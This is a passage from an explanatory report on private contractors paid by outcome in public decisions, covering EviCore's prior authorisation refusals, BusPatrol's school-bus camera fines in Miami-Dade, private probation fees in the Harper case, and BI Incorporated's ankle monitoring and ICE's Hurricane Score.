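EviCore uses the same guidelines for clients on risk contracts and clients on flat-rate contracts, so comparing the two could test whether pay affects its decisions. If requests with similar scores went to reviewers more often under risk contracts, that would be strong evidence that it does. Nobody has published such a comparison. Even on a flat rate, though, EviCore has to show savings to keep its clients.

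Published refusal rates don't show whether EviCore's financial interests affect its decisions. In Arkansas, EviCore has refused almost 20% of requests in full or in part since 2021, compared with about 7% for Medicare Advantage plans in 2022. But EviCore handles expensive specialist services, which insurers have more reason to question than routine ones. It also processed over 60% of CVS's prior authorisation requests, and the Senate subcommittee found that the refusal rates for those services stayed stable from 2019 to 2022. This makes it less likely that EviCore kept raising the cut-off for that client.

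### EviCore's public clients

Most of the people EviCore makes decisions about have private insurance, but ProPublica reports that its clients also include some Medicare and Medicaid contractors. In 2018, a CMS audit of the insurer Health Care Service Corporation found that EviCore had played a role in "inappropriate denials" for 30 patients because it had not kept its cancer guidelines up to date. EviCore then retrained its staff. The audit did not attribute the denials to the cut-off.

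Vermont's Medicaid programme used EviCore for years to review advanced scans. In a 2019 presentation to the state, EviCore reported refusing between 6.1% and almost 15% of heart scan requests, depending on the quarter. Requests also fell, by 16% for radiology and by 38% for cardiology in a little over a year. EviCore calls this the "sentinel effect" and attributes it to doctors ordering fewer inappropriate tests. Doctors say the effort of fighting EviCore also discourages legitimate requests. The refusal rate doesn't measure either effect, because it covers only the requests that doctors submit.

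Vermont said it did not believe EviCore's recommendations were unfair. It ended the contract because it no longer required prior authorisation for those scans.

### What regulators require and what they can see

Since January 2024, CMS has allowed Medicare Advantage plans to use their own coverage criteria only where traditional Medicare's are not fully established. A plan may refuse care in a particular kind of facility only if the patient does not meet Medicare's criteria for care there. Under this rule, a plan can't end a nursing stay merely because similar patients left earlier. But the rule doesn't prevent a firm from sending more requests to reviewers, since the reviewers can still apply the correct criteria.

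Enforcement depends on the data CMS collects. When the subcommittee reported in 2024, those data did not separate types of care, so they could not show that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for skilled nursing facilities had risen ninefold while its overall rate changed by only 0.3 percentage points. The subcommittee recommended that CMS collect figures for each type of care and audit insurers whose refusals rise sharply. In *AI-Generated Denials*, Ziegler (2026) also argues that the government must demand more information from these insurers, because AI has made their decisions less accurate and harder to examine.

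## School-bus cameras and a share of the fines

In January 2026, about 8,000 drivers in Miami-Dade County, Florida, who had contested tickets for illegally passing a school bus were still waiting for a hearing, nine months after the county stopped issuing the tickets. These cases are much easier to judge than whether a patient needs three weeks in a nursing facility, because the rule is short and the evidence is a video that anyone can watch. Wrongful tickets should therefore be rare and easy to correct.

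BusPatrol, the company that ran the cameras, kept 70% of each fine. It has fitted cameras to about 35,000 buses in 24 states, according to a 2026 investigation of its contracts by Bloomberg Businessweek and the non-profit newsroom Type Investigations.

### From the camera to the fine

When a school bus stops for children, it swings out a stop sign called a stop arm. Florida law then requires drivers in both directions to stop, unless a raised median separates them from the bus.

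The cameras switch on when the stop arm goes out, and they can read number plates up to eight lanes away. Software flags the cars that pass. At this stage, only the people who configure the software can prevent a wrong ticket. In principle they could prevent many, because the system records where each bus stopped and could exclude oncoming cars wherever a map shows a raised median.

BusPatrol then selects clips and sends them to the police. Under the agreement in Miami-Dade County's *Resolution No. R-30-24* (2024), it had 30 days to do this, and the police had another 30 days to review the evidence. Officers could reject any case. BusPatrol reimbursed the police by the hour for their time, whether they approved or dismissed a case, so the department gained nothing from approving more.

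If the police approved the case, BusPatrol mailed a $225 notice to the car's owner and collected the money. At this stage, the firm could still stop a wrong ticket by checking that the police had approved it. The owner had 30 days to pay or ask for a hearing. Owners who did neither were supposed to get a traffic citation, with a higher fine and the possible loss of their licence.

A hearing was the driver's only chance to put their case to someone other than BusPatrol and the police, but Miami-Dade held no hearings before it suspended the cameras.

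### A contract signed in twelve days

Florida authorised bus cameras from July 2023. BusPatrol lobbied for that law and then for permission to take a share of the fines, spending up to $1.4 million in all, according to *‘Stealing from us’*, a Miami Herald investigation with The Tributary, a Florida newsroom. On 16 August the Miami-Dade school board asked its staff to explore whether cameras were feasible, and twelve days later staff signed a contract with BusPatrol.

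No other company got the chance to bid. The Miami Herald's *Audit reveals weak vetting of Miami-Dade’s troubled school bus camera program* explains that the district used an exemption for contracts that bring in less than $50,000. This contract brought in $32 million in about a year. The district's auditors found no documents showing that anyone had checked BusPatrol's record with other clients. BusPatrol replied that the audit had confirmed the purchase followed the rules. The auditors agreed, but thought the district should have done more than the rules required.

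BusPatrol installed the cameras at no upfront cost to the district, which is presumably why the exemption seemed to fit. In return, it took 70% of the fines for the first two years and was due 60% after that, so drivers would pay for the cameras.

### Tickets for lawful driving

The programme started in May 2024 and brought in $19.5 million in its first six months. By 19 December the county had issued 120,000 notices.

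More than 250 people answered the reporters' request for experiences with the cameras. At least 16 said they had been fined while driving on the far side of a raised median. In some cases BusPatrol's own pictures showed the median between the car and the bus, so these tickets were plainly wrongful. But people with a grievance are more likely to answer such a request, so estimating how common the mistake was would require a random sample of the videos.

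Sheriff's deputies had rejected 27,440 cases by February 2025. The county had issued at least 120,000 notices by then, so the deputies had rejected at most 19% of the cases they had decided. Their review was more than a formality, but they still let through mistakes that were visible on the video.

By the end of January 2025, only five challenges to the tickets had entered the court system. The sheriff's office blamed technical problems with the court clerk's filing portal. Two days after the reporters asked the sheriff's office about the delay, the courts received nearly 1,000 more challenges.

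Miami-Dade also has speed cameras in school zones, and drivers who contest those tickets do get hearings. The table compares the two systems using preliminary figures from the state highway safety department's *School Bus and School Zone Camera Summary Report 2025* (FLHSMV, 2025).

| | Bus cameras | School-zone speed cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Notices issued | 202,479 | 252,873 |
| Paid | 145,045 (72%) | 170,404 (67%) |
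| Contested | 8,111 (4.0%) | 2,129 (0.8%) |
| Upheld | 0 | 1,598 |
| Dismissed | 0 | 531 |

Hearing officers dismissed 25% of the contested speeding notices, or 0.2% of all notices issued. The bus cameras had an overturn rate of zero on either measure, because nobody had decided any of the challenges. An official who saw only the overturn rate could mistake this for perfect accuracy. The 25% can't be applied to the bus-camera tickets, since the offences and fines are different, but those tickets were nearly five times as likely to be contested as the speeding notices.

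### The suspension and the two audits

Sheriff Rosie Cordero-Stutz withdrew her deputies from the programme on 17 April 2025 because of errors in the paperwork. Florida law requires police review, so her withdrawal stopped the programme altogether. According to WPLG Local 10's *Miami-Dade sheriff suspends school bus citation program over costly errors* (2025), the citations sent to people who had ignored their first notice listed a fine of $225 instead of the $344 the law required, and some had the wrong ticket number.

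On 28 April the chief judge dismissed 5,450 of these citations. Miami-Dade County Public Schools' *Authorization for the Superintendent to Negotiate and Execute an Interlocal Agreement* (2026) acknowledged that, nine months later, nobody had told the drivers. BusPatrol said it had been waiting for confirmed instructions from the public bodies.

The first of two reports by the school district's auditors, in September 2025, dealt mainly with the contract and the money. BusPatrol collected the fines and told the district each month how much had come in, and the district had no process for checking the figure. The district had received about $9.7 million. The state's count of paid notices, at $225 each, comes to $32.6 million, which is close to the total BusPatrol reported. This is only mildly reassuring, because camera companies also supply much of the state's data.

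The second audit, in early 2026, examined how the programme worked. The auditors found that BusPatrol had sent tickets to drivers after the police had voided the charges, Type Investigations reports. BusPatrol objected to the findings, but in a cover memo to Miami-Dade County Public Schools' *Audit of the District's School Bus Safety Program* (2026), the chief auditor wrote that parts of the company's response contradicted themselves or did not match the evidence. Mailing a voided ticket is a more serious failure than flagging a lawful driver, because the firm was overriding the one check that the law required. Without a count of these tickets, though, it is unclear whether they were a few clerical errors or a regular practice.

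### Did the new contract change the incentive?

The cameras returned on 4 May 2026, and fines resumed two weeks later. The Miami Herald's *Miami-Dade Public Schools relaunching controversial bus camera program* reports that, under the new terms, the district pays BusPatrol $225 per bus per month and the company also gets $65 from each $225 ticket.

The last two rows of the table are estimates that assume 900 buses and 145,000 paid tickets a year, about as many tickets as drivers paid under the original programme. They also assume that BusPatrol earns its $65 only when the driver pays, and that the rest of the fine goes to the district.

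| | Original contract | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee per bus | none | $225 |
| BusPatrol's share of a fine | $157.50, then $135 after two years | $65 |
| District's share of a fine | $67.50, then $90 after two years | $160 |
| BusPatrol's yearly income | $22.8 million | $11.9 million |
| District's yearly income, after the monthly fees | $9.8 million | $20.8 million |

BusPatrol's stake in each ticket has fallen by more than half, but about 80% of its income would still come from tickets. The district's stake has more than doubled. If better driving halved the number of tickets, BusPatrol would lose 40% of its income and the district would lose 56%. The new terms therefore move much of the financial interest in fines from the company to the public body that hired it.

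The new terms also do little to make BusPatrol more selective about the clips it sends to the police. Suppose an officer's time costs $60 an hour, each clip takes two minutes to review, and BusPatrol still pays for that time. Each clip then costs the firm $2 to send. If 72% of drivers pay, an approved clip was worth about $113 to BusPatrol under the old terms and is worth about $47 now. The firm used to profit from sending any clip with more than a 1.8% chance of approval, and that threshold is now 4.3%. Charging the firm about $43 for each rejected clip would raise the threshold to 50%.

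The checks on tickets have improved more than the financial incentive has. Deputies now compare each video with a questionnaire before they approve a ticket. According to Miami-Dade County Public Schools, a 2025 state law gives drivers 60 days instead of 30 to contest a notice and requires the notice to explain how to get a hearing and see the video. Judges from a state agency hold the hearings, mostly online. The judges cost about $211 an hour whatever they decide, which matters because the constitution bars judges from deciding cases in which they have a financial stake.

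In Miami-Dade County Public Schools' *Authorization to Negotiate Memorandum of Understanding with the Division of Administrative Hearings* (2026), one board member proposed that BusPatrol help pay for hearings under the new contract. That would give the firm only a small incentive to avoid disputes. Another board member had estimated that clearing the backlog of 8,600 challenges would cost at least $300,000, or about $35 each. If 4% of drivers contest their tickets, hearings would cost an average of about $1.40 per ticket issued.

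The sheriff said all outstanding citations from the original programme had been dismissed, according to School Bus Fleet's *Florida District Relaunches BusPatrol School Bus Camera Program With New Safeguards*. That does not help people who had already paid, including any who were on the far side of a median.

### What other public bodies earned

Miami-Dade's original deal was better for the county than many others. BusPatrol often takes 60% of the fines and also charges a monthly technology fee of up to $400 per bus, which the public body pays from its own share. Richmond, Virginia, was supposed to keep 40% of net revenue. After paying $37,800 a month in fees, it kept 11% of the total, or about $499,000 over the school years from 2021 to 2024.

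Montgomery County, Maryland, kept none of the fines from its school-bus cameras for the first three years. By mid-2019 it had sent almost $21 million to BusPatrol and the previous camera operator, and had spent another $750,000 of its own money reviewing citations. After renegotiating, it kept about $18.5 million between 2019 and 2024 and set aside roughly $40 million for BusPatrol.

BusPatrol says these terms let it recover its spending on equipment and operations. It says running the cameras often costs as much as the fines bring in, or more, and that it covers any shortfall itself. It also says its fees are higher where clients buy extras such as bus tracking. The company takes a risk when it installs thousands of cameras for free, so a large share of the fines isn't proof of excessive profit. But a firm that has already paid for the cameras needs a steady supply of tickets to get its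 money back.

This way of paying for bus cameras has failed before. Force Multiplier Solutions, founded in Louisiana in 2009, also installed cameras for free and recovered the cost from fines. One of its main clients was the agency that ran school buses in Dallas County, Texas. The programme drove the agency deep into debt, and in 2017 local reporters uncovered evidence of bribes and kickbacks. Dallas voters dissolved the agency, and its superintendent and the firm's chief executive both pleaded guilty to federal charges and went to prison. BusPatrol, founded that year, bought the firm's assets and took over some of its contracts, including Montgomery County's. The corruption is not evidence of wrongdoing by BusPatrol, but the debt shows that cameras installed for free can still leave a public body with heavy losses.

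### Do the cameras protect children?

BusPatrol's main evidence that its tickets deter drivers is that more than 90% of those who get a first ticket do not get a second. This evidence is weak. If drivers who had been caught once had a 10% chance of being caught again, with or without a ticket, 90% of ticketed drivers would get no second ticket even though the tickets changed nothing. To measure the tickets' effect, we would need to know how often similar drivers reoffend when nobody fines them.

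The number of tickets per bus is more informative. Montgomery County issued 36 per active camera in 2020 and 34 in 2025. Because the pandemic closed schools for part of 2020, the number per day of driving may have fallen considerably more.

Businessweek's reporters obtained ticket totals from 17 public agencies:

| Change since the programme began | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Tickets per bus rose | 7 |
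| Total tickets rose, but the programme was very new or there were no figures per camera | 3 |
| Tickets per bus fell | 3 |
| Total tickets fell | 4 |

Even where tickets fell, drivers may not have changed their behaviour. In 6 of the 15 communities with data on reviews, officers were rejecting a growing share of the clips, which would reduce tickets even if no more drivers stopped. In other places, measures besides cameras may have contributed. Suffolk County, New York, where tickets fell by more than 35% in three years, must spend 20% of the revenue on safety campaigns. Westchester County, a BusPatrol client in the same state, reports that illegal passings have fallen by nearly 24% since its programme began in October 2024, and credits the programme.

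It's harder still to show that cameras prevent injuries. A Kansas education department survey counted 1,279 student deaths in the US around the loading and unloading of school buses over 55 years. A school bus was the vehicle involved in 57% of them, which leaves about ten deaths a year nationwide involving other vehicles. A single county could therefore need decades of data to show a meaningful trend. BusPatrol points out that official data also leave out near misses, and that the Governors Highway Safety Association recommends stop-arm cameras.

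Public auditors have been less convinced that the cameras improve safety. Montgomery County's inspector general found no evidence of fewer collisions, better public safety or fewer violations. Florida's highway safety department concluded that its data were not yet sufficient to assess safety. Neither finding shows that the cameras have no benefit, and neither body compared buses with cameras to similar buses without them. The best test would put cameras on every bus but send tickets from only some. Miami-Dade's two-week warning period was far too short to serve as a baseline.

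There is better evidence that many tickets go to confused drivers. At Montgomery County's ten most ticketed locations, 89% of the tickets in fiscal year 2025 went to drivers coming toward the bus in the opposite lanes. In a 2024 federal survey, drivers were wrong about half the time about the rule for opposite lanes on roads without a median. The county's own school bus drivers received more than 300 tickets between 2015 and 2023 for passing each other's buses. Most of these tickets are correct under the law, but clearer road design might prevent more violations than another fine. David Moon, a state legislator, has argued for adding medians and moving the most ticketed stops. The county says most of those stops are low-risk and moving them could create new dangers for students.

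### Where the errors came from

Poor configuration probably explains the median tickets better than a plan to fine innocent people does. BusPatrol says it designed its system to capture potential violations and leaves the decision to the police. This division is reasonable if the police have time to look carefully. In Miami-Dade, more than 400 notices a day overwhelmed the police, according to Jacksonville Today's *School bus cameras failed in Miami. Now they're in Duval* (2026).

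Several of the worst failures also cost BusPatrol money. The citations with the wrong fine listed too low an amount, and a judge threw them out. More than 40,000 people neither paid nor contested their notices, yet never received the citations that would have made them pay. The district risked losing nearly $10 million in fines as a result, and BusPatrol's 70% share would have been about $7 million. In the Miami Herald's *Audit* story, BusPatrol says it delayed the citations partly to be lenient while drivers got used to the cameras. Whatever the reason, a company trying to collect as much as possible from drivers would have made sending those citations a priority.

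The fee helps explain why the mistakes lasted, since BusPatrol earned as much from a wrongful ticket as from a correct one if the driver paid. Wayne Coats, the sheriff of Harnett County, North Carolina, said BusPatrol "was not happy" when his officers rejected cases where stopping would have been dangerous. BusPatrol says the police have sole discretion. Coats's account is only one person's recollection, but it describes the kind of pressure one would expect such a fee to create.

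The public bodies' financial interests deserve at least as much attention. In Miami-Dade, the school district received 30% of the fines and failed to check the company or its figures. The sheriff's office was only reimbursed for its costs, and the sheriff stopped the programme. She had other reasons to act, including bad publicity, so this case alone can't show that money explains the difference. Still, it helped that the agency with the power to stop the tickets did not depend on them for income.

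Duval County, which includes Jacksonville, has given up that separation. BusPatrol ranked first of six bidders in a proper competition, and the county negotiated a 50% share of the fines from cameras on more than 900 buses. The officers who review the videos work for the school district's own police, so the district earns $112.50 from each $225 fine they approve.

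## Firms paid for each month of supervision: private probation and immigration monitoring

Firms that supervise people on probation often charge by the month, whereas BusPatrol earns money when a driver pays a fine. Probation firms that charge this way earn most from the people who take longest to finish. In Gardendale, Alabama, the firm allegedly also decided how long probation would last.

Gardendale's municipal court handles traffic offences and misdemeanours. If a defendant couldn't pay her fine immediately, the judge put her on probation until she had paid. For nearly two decades, Professional Probation Services (PPS) supervised these people at no cost to the city. It charged each of them $40 a month, which it took out of their monthly payment before passing the rest to the court.

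Three probationers sued, and their case led to the clearest American ruling on private firms that profit from their own decisions. PPS used paper forms, so the case did not involve software or algorithms.

### Blank forms in Gardendale

The judge signed two forms for each defendant, according to Newsom's (2020) opinion for the federal appeals court in *Harper v. Professional Probation Services Inc*. On the first, the judge wrote the length of probation and any special conditions. The second had spaces for the length of probation, the total fine and the payment schedule, plus a list of possible conditions. The judge signed the second form blank and gave it to Professional Probation Services to complete.

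The court had to accept the plaintiffs' allegations as true because PPS asked for a dismissal before the evidence was tested. According to those allegations, PPS typically wrote 24 months on the second form when the judge had ordered 12. It also added conditions, such as random drug tests, and raised one plaintiff's fine from $282 to $382. No judge reviewed these changes, but probationers who didn't comply with them could go to jail, and one plaintiff, Gina Harper, was jailed.

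PPS gained from longer terms. A higher fine could therefore help it by taking longer to pay off, even if the extra money went to the court. Suppose a probationer can afford $70 a month, which leaves $30 for the fine after PPS takes its $40 fee. She needs 10 months to pay off $282 and 13 months to pay off $382, so PPS collects $520 from her instead of $400. If she can afford only $40 a month, the fee takes all of it and she never reduces the fine.

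The plaintiffs also alleged that PPS often misreported people as non-compliant. For example, the contract let probationers reschedule appointments, but PPS treated rescheduling as a violation, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Catherine Harper, et al v. Professional Probation Services, Inc*.

The arrangement ended soon after the lawsuit began. In November 2017 the municipal judge ordered probationers to stop reporting to PPS and paying it, and the company left Gardendale. The city and the judge settled, agreeing to offer payment plans without an extra fee. PPS continued to contest the case and won in the district court, but lost on appeal in September 2020. It then reached a confidential settlement before any ruling on the evidence, according to *Gina Harper, et al. v. Professional Probation Services, Inc., et al*, an account by the Southern Poverty Law Center, which represented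 the plaintiffs. The Southern Poverty Law Center's *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal* (2022), filed jointly with PPS in November 2022, ended the claims for good and left each side to pay its own costs.

The contract shows that PPS had an incentive to keep people on probation, but no court found that it had lengthened anyone's term. Comparing the two forms for each probationer would have provided much of the evidence needed to tell whether it had.

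### Probation companies in other states

Human Rights Watch's *Set up to Fail* describes the same business model in Florida, Kentucky, Missouri and Tennessee, based on interviews there with probationers, judges and lawyers in 2016 and 2017. Probation companies typically charged the courts nothing and made their money from fees paid by the people they supervised. Many also sold the courses, drug tests and monitoring devices that judges required. In some Tennessee and Florida cases, when a person could pay only part of what they owed, the company's officer decided how to split the payment between the company and the court.

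Cindy Rodriguez, a Tennessee woman living on disability payments of $753 a month, owed the court $578 after a shoplifting charge. A monthly fee of $35 to $45 would have added $420 to $540 over her probation term of almost a year, nearly as much as the original debt. Each drug test cost her about $20 more, although her offence had nothing to do with drugs. She sold her van and lost her apartment.

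The researchers found few people in these four states who had gone to jail because they couldn't pay court costs and supervision fees. More often, people faced jail because they had missed a class or test they couldn't afford. This makes the effect of the fees harder to see in official records, which would show a missed drug test but not the lack of money behind it.

Other lawsuits have ended much like Harper's. Providence Community Corrections, which supervised Rodriguez, agreed to pay $14 million. Another firm, Sentinel, paid $130,000 to settle a case about drug tests that no court had ordered, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. In 2022 a judge approved a settlement that bars Giles County, Tennessee, from funding probation with fees from the people on it. *Federal Court Approves Class Action Settlement in Giles County Private Probation Lawsuit*, by the plaintiffs' law firm,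 HSPRD, reports a $2 million payment, most of it for nearly 4,000 people. These settlements suggest that Gardendale was not an isolated case. They don't show whether people stay on probation longer under private firms than under public officers handling similar cases.

### When a financial stake disqualifies a judge

The plaintiffs in Harper didn't need to prove that money changed a decision. Under the constitutional rule they relied on, a financial interest is enough if it creates a "possible temptation" for an average person acting as a judge. Newsom traces the rule through three Supreme Court cases.

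In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a village mayor also sat as a judge. He received extra pay only when he convicted someone, and part of the money from fines went to the village. The Supreme Court threw out Tumey's conviction because of both the mayor's own financial interest and the village's.

In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the mayor earned the same whatever he decided, but he was responsible for his town's finances, and fines made up a substantial part of its income. The Court held that this was still too much of a temptation. *Ward* matters for the agencies in this report as well as the firms, because a public body that depends on fines can have a disqualifying interest even if none of its officials profits personally.

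Under *Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980), an official who imposes a penalty isn't acting as a judge if the person penalized can have the facts and the law fully reviewed afterwards. The strict neutrality rule for judges then applies only to the reviewer.

PPS was not a judge either, but the rule also covers others who do a judge's work. The Supreme Court had already applied it to a state board of private optometrists that could revoke their competitors' licences. Newsom reasoned that setting a binding sentence is a judge's work, and that PPS did this work because its changes to sentences were final and nobody reviewed them. Its income depended directly on how long people stayed on probation, so it could not lawfully decide how long they stayed. The court also held that a private company counts as part of the state for this purpose when the state has given it a judge's work.

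PPS replied that the judge had signed the forms. The district court had accepted this argument, but the appeals court rejected it because signing a blank form in advance is not a review of what someone later writes on it. PPS's argument would let a court hand its decisions to a company with a financial stake, a result that Newsom wrote "can't be the law." Nobody would be responsible, because the court would have no stake and the company would not be a judge.

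### Does a firm that supplies a score act as a judge?

Many firms in this report could make a stronger version of PPS's argument, because an official sees their software's score or recommendation before signing the decision.

Such a firm can point out that officials don't have to follow a score. Officials regularly rely on information from people with an interest in the result, including the parties themselves, and the law doesn't require all of those people to be as neutral as a judge. In Gardendale the judge signed before the decision was made, whereas an official who receives a score can ask for more evidence or ignore it. The firm's argument is stronger still under *Marshall* if the person can also appeal to someone who considers the facts afresh. Some firms, such as those that charge courts the same fee whatever the risk score, have no direct stake in a bad score.

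The counterargument is that an official who signs after seeing the score can exercise as little judgment as one who signs before it. The official may have too little time to disagree with the score, or may risk discipline for doing so, as naviHealth's staff reportedly did. The score then decides the case in practice. A firm that chooses the cut-off has also influenced thousands of decisions before any official opens a file, which seems similar to filling in the forms in advance.

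Under current law, the firm probably has the stronger argument, provided that officials can and do disagree with the software. Newsom's reasoning depended on PPS's changes being binding and final, and advice is neither. The case would then depend on how officials behave. Examples of officials following the score even when the file plainly contradicted it would be stronger evidence that they defer to the software. Following the score 98% of the time wouldn't settle the question, because the software might be right that often.

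If a plaintiff did get past this point, software could make it easier to prove that the harm came from the company's policy or custom and not just from an individual employee. The civil rights law used in *Harper* requires this for a company to be liable. The plaintiffs there had to allege a pattern of altered forms, but a cut-off that the company's software applies to everyone looks much more like a policy.

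Newsom's opinion doesn't discuss software, and his court's rulings bind federal courts only in Alabama, Georgia and Florida, which includes Miami-Dade. Among the earlier cases, BusPatrol came closest to PPS's position when it mailed tickets that the police had voided, because no official then supported the decision. BusPatrol could reply that drivers had a right to a hearing, but that reply is weak for a period when the county held none.

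### BI Incorporated and the price of an ankle monitor

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has the largest supervision programme in this report. It monitors about 180,000 people who live outside detention while their immigration cases proceed, or after a judge has ordered them to leave the country. BI Incorporated has run the main programme since 2004. Its parent, the GEO Group, also runs immigration detention centres.

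In immigration monitoring, the government pays rather than the people under supervision. GEO Group (2025) announced that BI's latest contract would run for one year from 1 October 2025, with an option for a second. Scripps News' *The big and growing business of ICE ankle monitors* (2026) gives the contract's initial value as $1.02 billion, of which ICE had so far committed $228.5 million. Federal Compass' *70CDCR25D00000062*, a contract-tracking record, lists only two offers for the contract.

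BI earns more when ICE supervises people more strictly. The least strict common option is SmartLINK, a phone app that checks a person's face and location when she reports in. The app costs ICE less than $1 a day per person, while an ankle monitor costs more than $2, according to The Straits Times' *Asylum seekers in US sue over ICE requiring more tracking devices*. ICE therefore pays over $365 more a year for each person it moves from the app to an ankle monitor. GEO also makes its highest profit margins on ankle monitors, according to Bloomberg Law's *GEO Group Sees Ankle Monitor Growth in Trump Immigration Push* (2025).

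In August 2026 GEO's chief executive, George Zoley, told investors that the number of people on ankle monitors had risen from 17,000 in 2025 to 54,000. If all the additional 37,000 had been using the app, their switch to monitors would be worth at least $13.5 million a year to GEO. That minimum is small beside the company's revenue of $732.1 million in a single quarter (Michigan Public, *Private prisons announce $1.4 billion in revenue as immigration detentions climb*, 2026), but Zoley expected further growth. In November 2025 GEO had forecast that the whole programme would grow to 465,000 people within two years, but by the following summer total enrolment had barely changed. The growth in monitors therefore came mostly from stricter supervision.

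ICE ordered that change in June 2025, when it told staff to use ankle monitors "whenever possible", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE expands use of ankle monitors for immigrants in Alternatives to Detention*. A year later, five migrants filed a class action to overturn the policy. The Amica Center for Immigrant Rights, one of the groups behind the suit, objects in *Lawsuit Targets New ICE Rule Causing Widespread Harm Through GPS Monitoring* (2026) that ICE imposes the devices without justifying them in each case. One of the migrants said she lost her cleaning job because customers didn't want a worker with an ankle monitor.

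The complaint notes that the policy benefits GEO, though the company isn't a defendant. A lawyer at another of the groups told Scripps News that profit was the real reason for the rule. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, denies that money played any part and says that the monitors track people more accurately. That is partly true, since ICE says the app can't track someone continuously on her own phone. But most people may not need such close tracking, because about 98% of those in the programme attend their court hearings.

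There are reasons to ask whether GEO influenced the June 2025 memo, though none of them shows that it did. GEO executives said in 2025 that they had been buying ankle monitors in anticipation of a policy change. ICE's acting director, David Venturella, is a former GEO executive, though he has told lawmakers that he has sold his shares. Much of the public discussion of the memo relies on leaks and court filings, and two groups are still suing to make ICE publish the full text. At a hearing on 18 November 2026, government lawyers argued that a copy released by mistake in another case had made the lawsuit pointless, according to WHQR's *Immigrant rights groups in Charlotte federal court press ICE* (2026).

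GEO can also earn money when supervision ends in detention. Its subsidiary BI is among the firms that help ICE locate people, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports criticism that GEO can profit from later detaining the people BI finds.

PPS had more direct control than BI appears to have. ICE officers choose the level of supervision, and ICE pays for the monitors out of its budget instead of collecting fines, so the temptation in *Ward* doesn't arise in the same way. ICE has also released many people from the programme early, which cost BI income. On an older page, *Tech and Privacy Questions*, ICE reported that about 90% of those who left the programme were moved to ordinary status without electronic supervision, and that most of these still had open cases.

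### The ankle monitors that weren't there

BI's records are a bigger concern than its formal powers. ICE's published figures showed the use of GPS ankle monitors rising from 16,444 in July 2022 to 56,805 at the start of December. ICE later admitted that this was wrong and that use had fallen sharply.

TRAC (2023), a research centre at Syracuse University that collects government data, traced the mistake to BI. It obtained the firm's reports on each participant through a freedom of information request, and the totals exactly matched ICE's false figures. BI had been sending ICE incorrect information every week, and ICE had published it without noticing the errors. In the corrected data, about one in nine of the people BI had listed as monitored had no device or app, and BI was not entitled to charge for them.

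TRAC estimated that the errors had inflated the programme's reported costs by perhaps 31%. It presumed that the payments due to BI were inflated too, but did not show that ICE had overpaid. It also found no evidence that anyone at BI had misreported on purpose. Still, errors of this kind would earn BI more money, and they show that ICE's oversight could miss a very large discrepancy for months.

### The Hurricane Score

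ICE officers regularly review whether to make each person's supervision stricter or lighter. They can consult, among other things, the Hurricane Score, a 1-to-5 estimate of the risk that someone will abscond. DHS's *Hurricane Score* entry, in a searchable copy of the department's 2025 AI inventory, lists a start date of February 2019.

The score comes from a statistical model trained on the records of people who have left the programme, from which it learns which features were common among those who absconded. An analyst or officer then enters the details of a current case. These include the person's number of violations, time in the programme and whether they have a travel document, according to a DHS letter described in *Biden administration surveillance and AI tools for tracking and ranking immigrants* (Parvini, Burke and Bedayn, 2024). The inventory also lists age and sex among the demographic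 variables.

DHS calls the model "quasi-binomial". Models of this type usually work with the odds of an event, meaning the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In the standard version,

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

where *p* is the probability of absconding, each *x* is a fact about the person, and each *b* is a weight learned from the old cases. The inventory entry gives neither the weights nor the cut-offs that turn *p* into a score from 1 to 5.

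A hypothetical example shows how much one entry in a file could matter. If each recorded violation doubled the odds of absconding, and someone with no violations had a 5% chance of absconding, one violation would raise her estimated risk to 9.5%, a second to 17.4% and a third to 29.6%. If two of the three were recording errors, the correct estimate would be 9.5%, and the officer would see a figure about three times too high. Even at 29.6%, about seven in ten people like her would not abscond.

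Sources disagree about how much officers rely on the score. *Automating Deportation* (2024), by the anti-deportation group Mijente, describes the score as seemingly one of the tools that determine release or the terms of electronic supervision. Eric Hysen, then DHS's chief AI officer, wrote that it "does not make decisions on detention, deportation, or surveillance" and only informs the officers who do. But DHS accepts that an inaccurate score could lead to stricter or more lenient requirements.

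People can't appeal the score. In the inventory, DHS says that law, operational limitations or government-wide guidance rules out an appeal, but it doesn't specify which. ICE tells people to take questions about their supervision to the local officer. That may help someone who objects to her ankle monitor, but it is much less useful for finding and correcting a false violation that contributed to her score.

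### Who supplies the data

DHS lists the Hurricane Score as developed in-house, which means BI isn't selling ICE a score. Nothing in the entry suggests that BI chose the weights or the cut-offs either. In-house development is unusual at DHS. Only 5% of the uses in an earlier inventory were built entirely within the department, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*.

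But BI supplies much of the information the programme runs on. It keeps the data it collects in its own database, TotalAccess. Its case specialists, who each handled about 125 people under the previous contract, report to ICE when someone doesn't comply. If the app can't match a person's face at check-in, BI staff or an ICE officer look at the photos before anyone takes action. The absconding rates on ICE's website also came from a BI report. The inventory doesn't name the database behind the training data, but the data consists of records of closed cases, which must come largely from BI because it has run the programme throughout.

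BI could therefore affect the scores without changing the model, and some of its past technology was poor enough to create false violations. *Fact Sheet on ICE FOIA Lawsuit*, by Just Futures Law, Mijente and Community Justice Exchange, describes a 2016 trial of SmartLINK in which 56% of facial recognition check-ins failed. It is based on records the groups obtained by suing ICE. ICE now reports that under 1% of check-ins produce a mismatch alert. It is unknown whether failed check-ins ever entered the training data as violations.

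The timing of the errors also matters. If BI's old records contained many false violations, violations would have predicted absconding poorly in the training data, and the model would have given them less weight. Over-reporting would do more damage if it started after the model was trained, because ICE would then apply the old weights to inflated counts.

The campaign groups found one case in which BI advises ICE directly. ICE required BI to assess every 60 days which people in a social-support scheme should move to the traditional programme, where BI presumably earns more. The groups call this a possible conflict of interest, and the concern is fair. However, the scheme had only 784 people in February 2023, and the fact sheet doesn't mention the Hurricane Score.

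### Has BI's interest affected the scores?

BI would gain if higher scores led officers to choose ankle monitors, and it supplies records that probably feed the model. But nobody has published evidence that BI over-reported violations, that scores were too high as a result, or that officers chose stricter supervision because of those scores. BI also has a reason not to exaggerate violations, because a programme full of them looks like a failure. In early 2023 figures from BI's own report, 94.9% of people counted as compliant.

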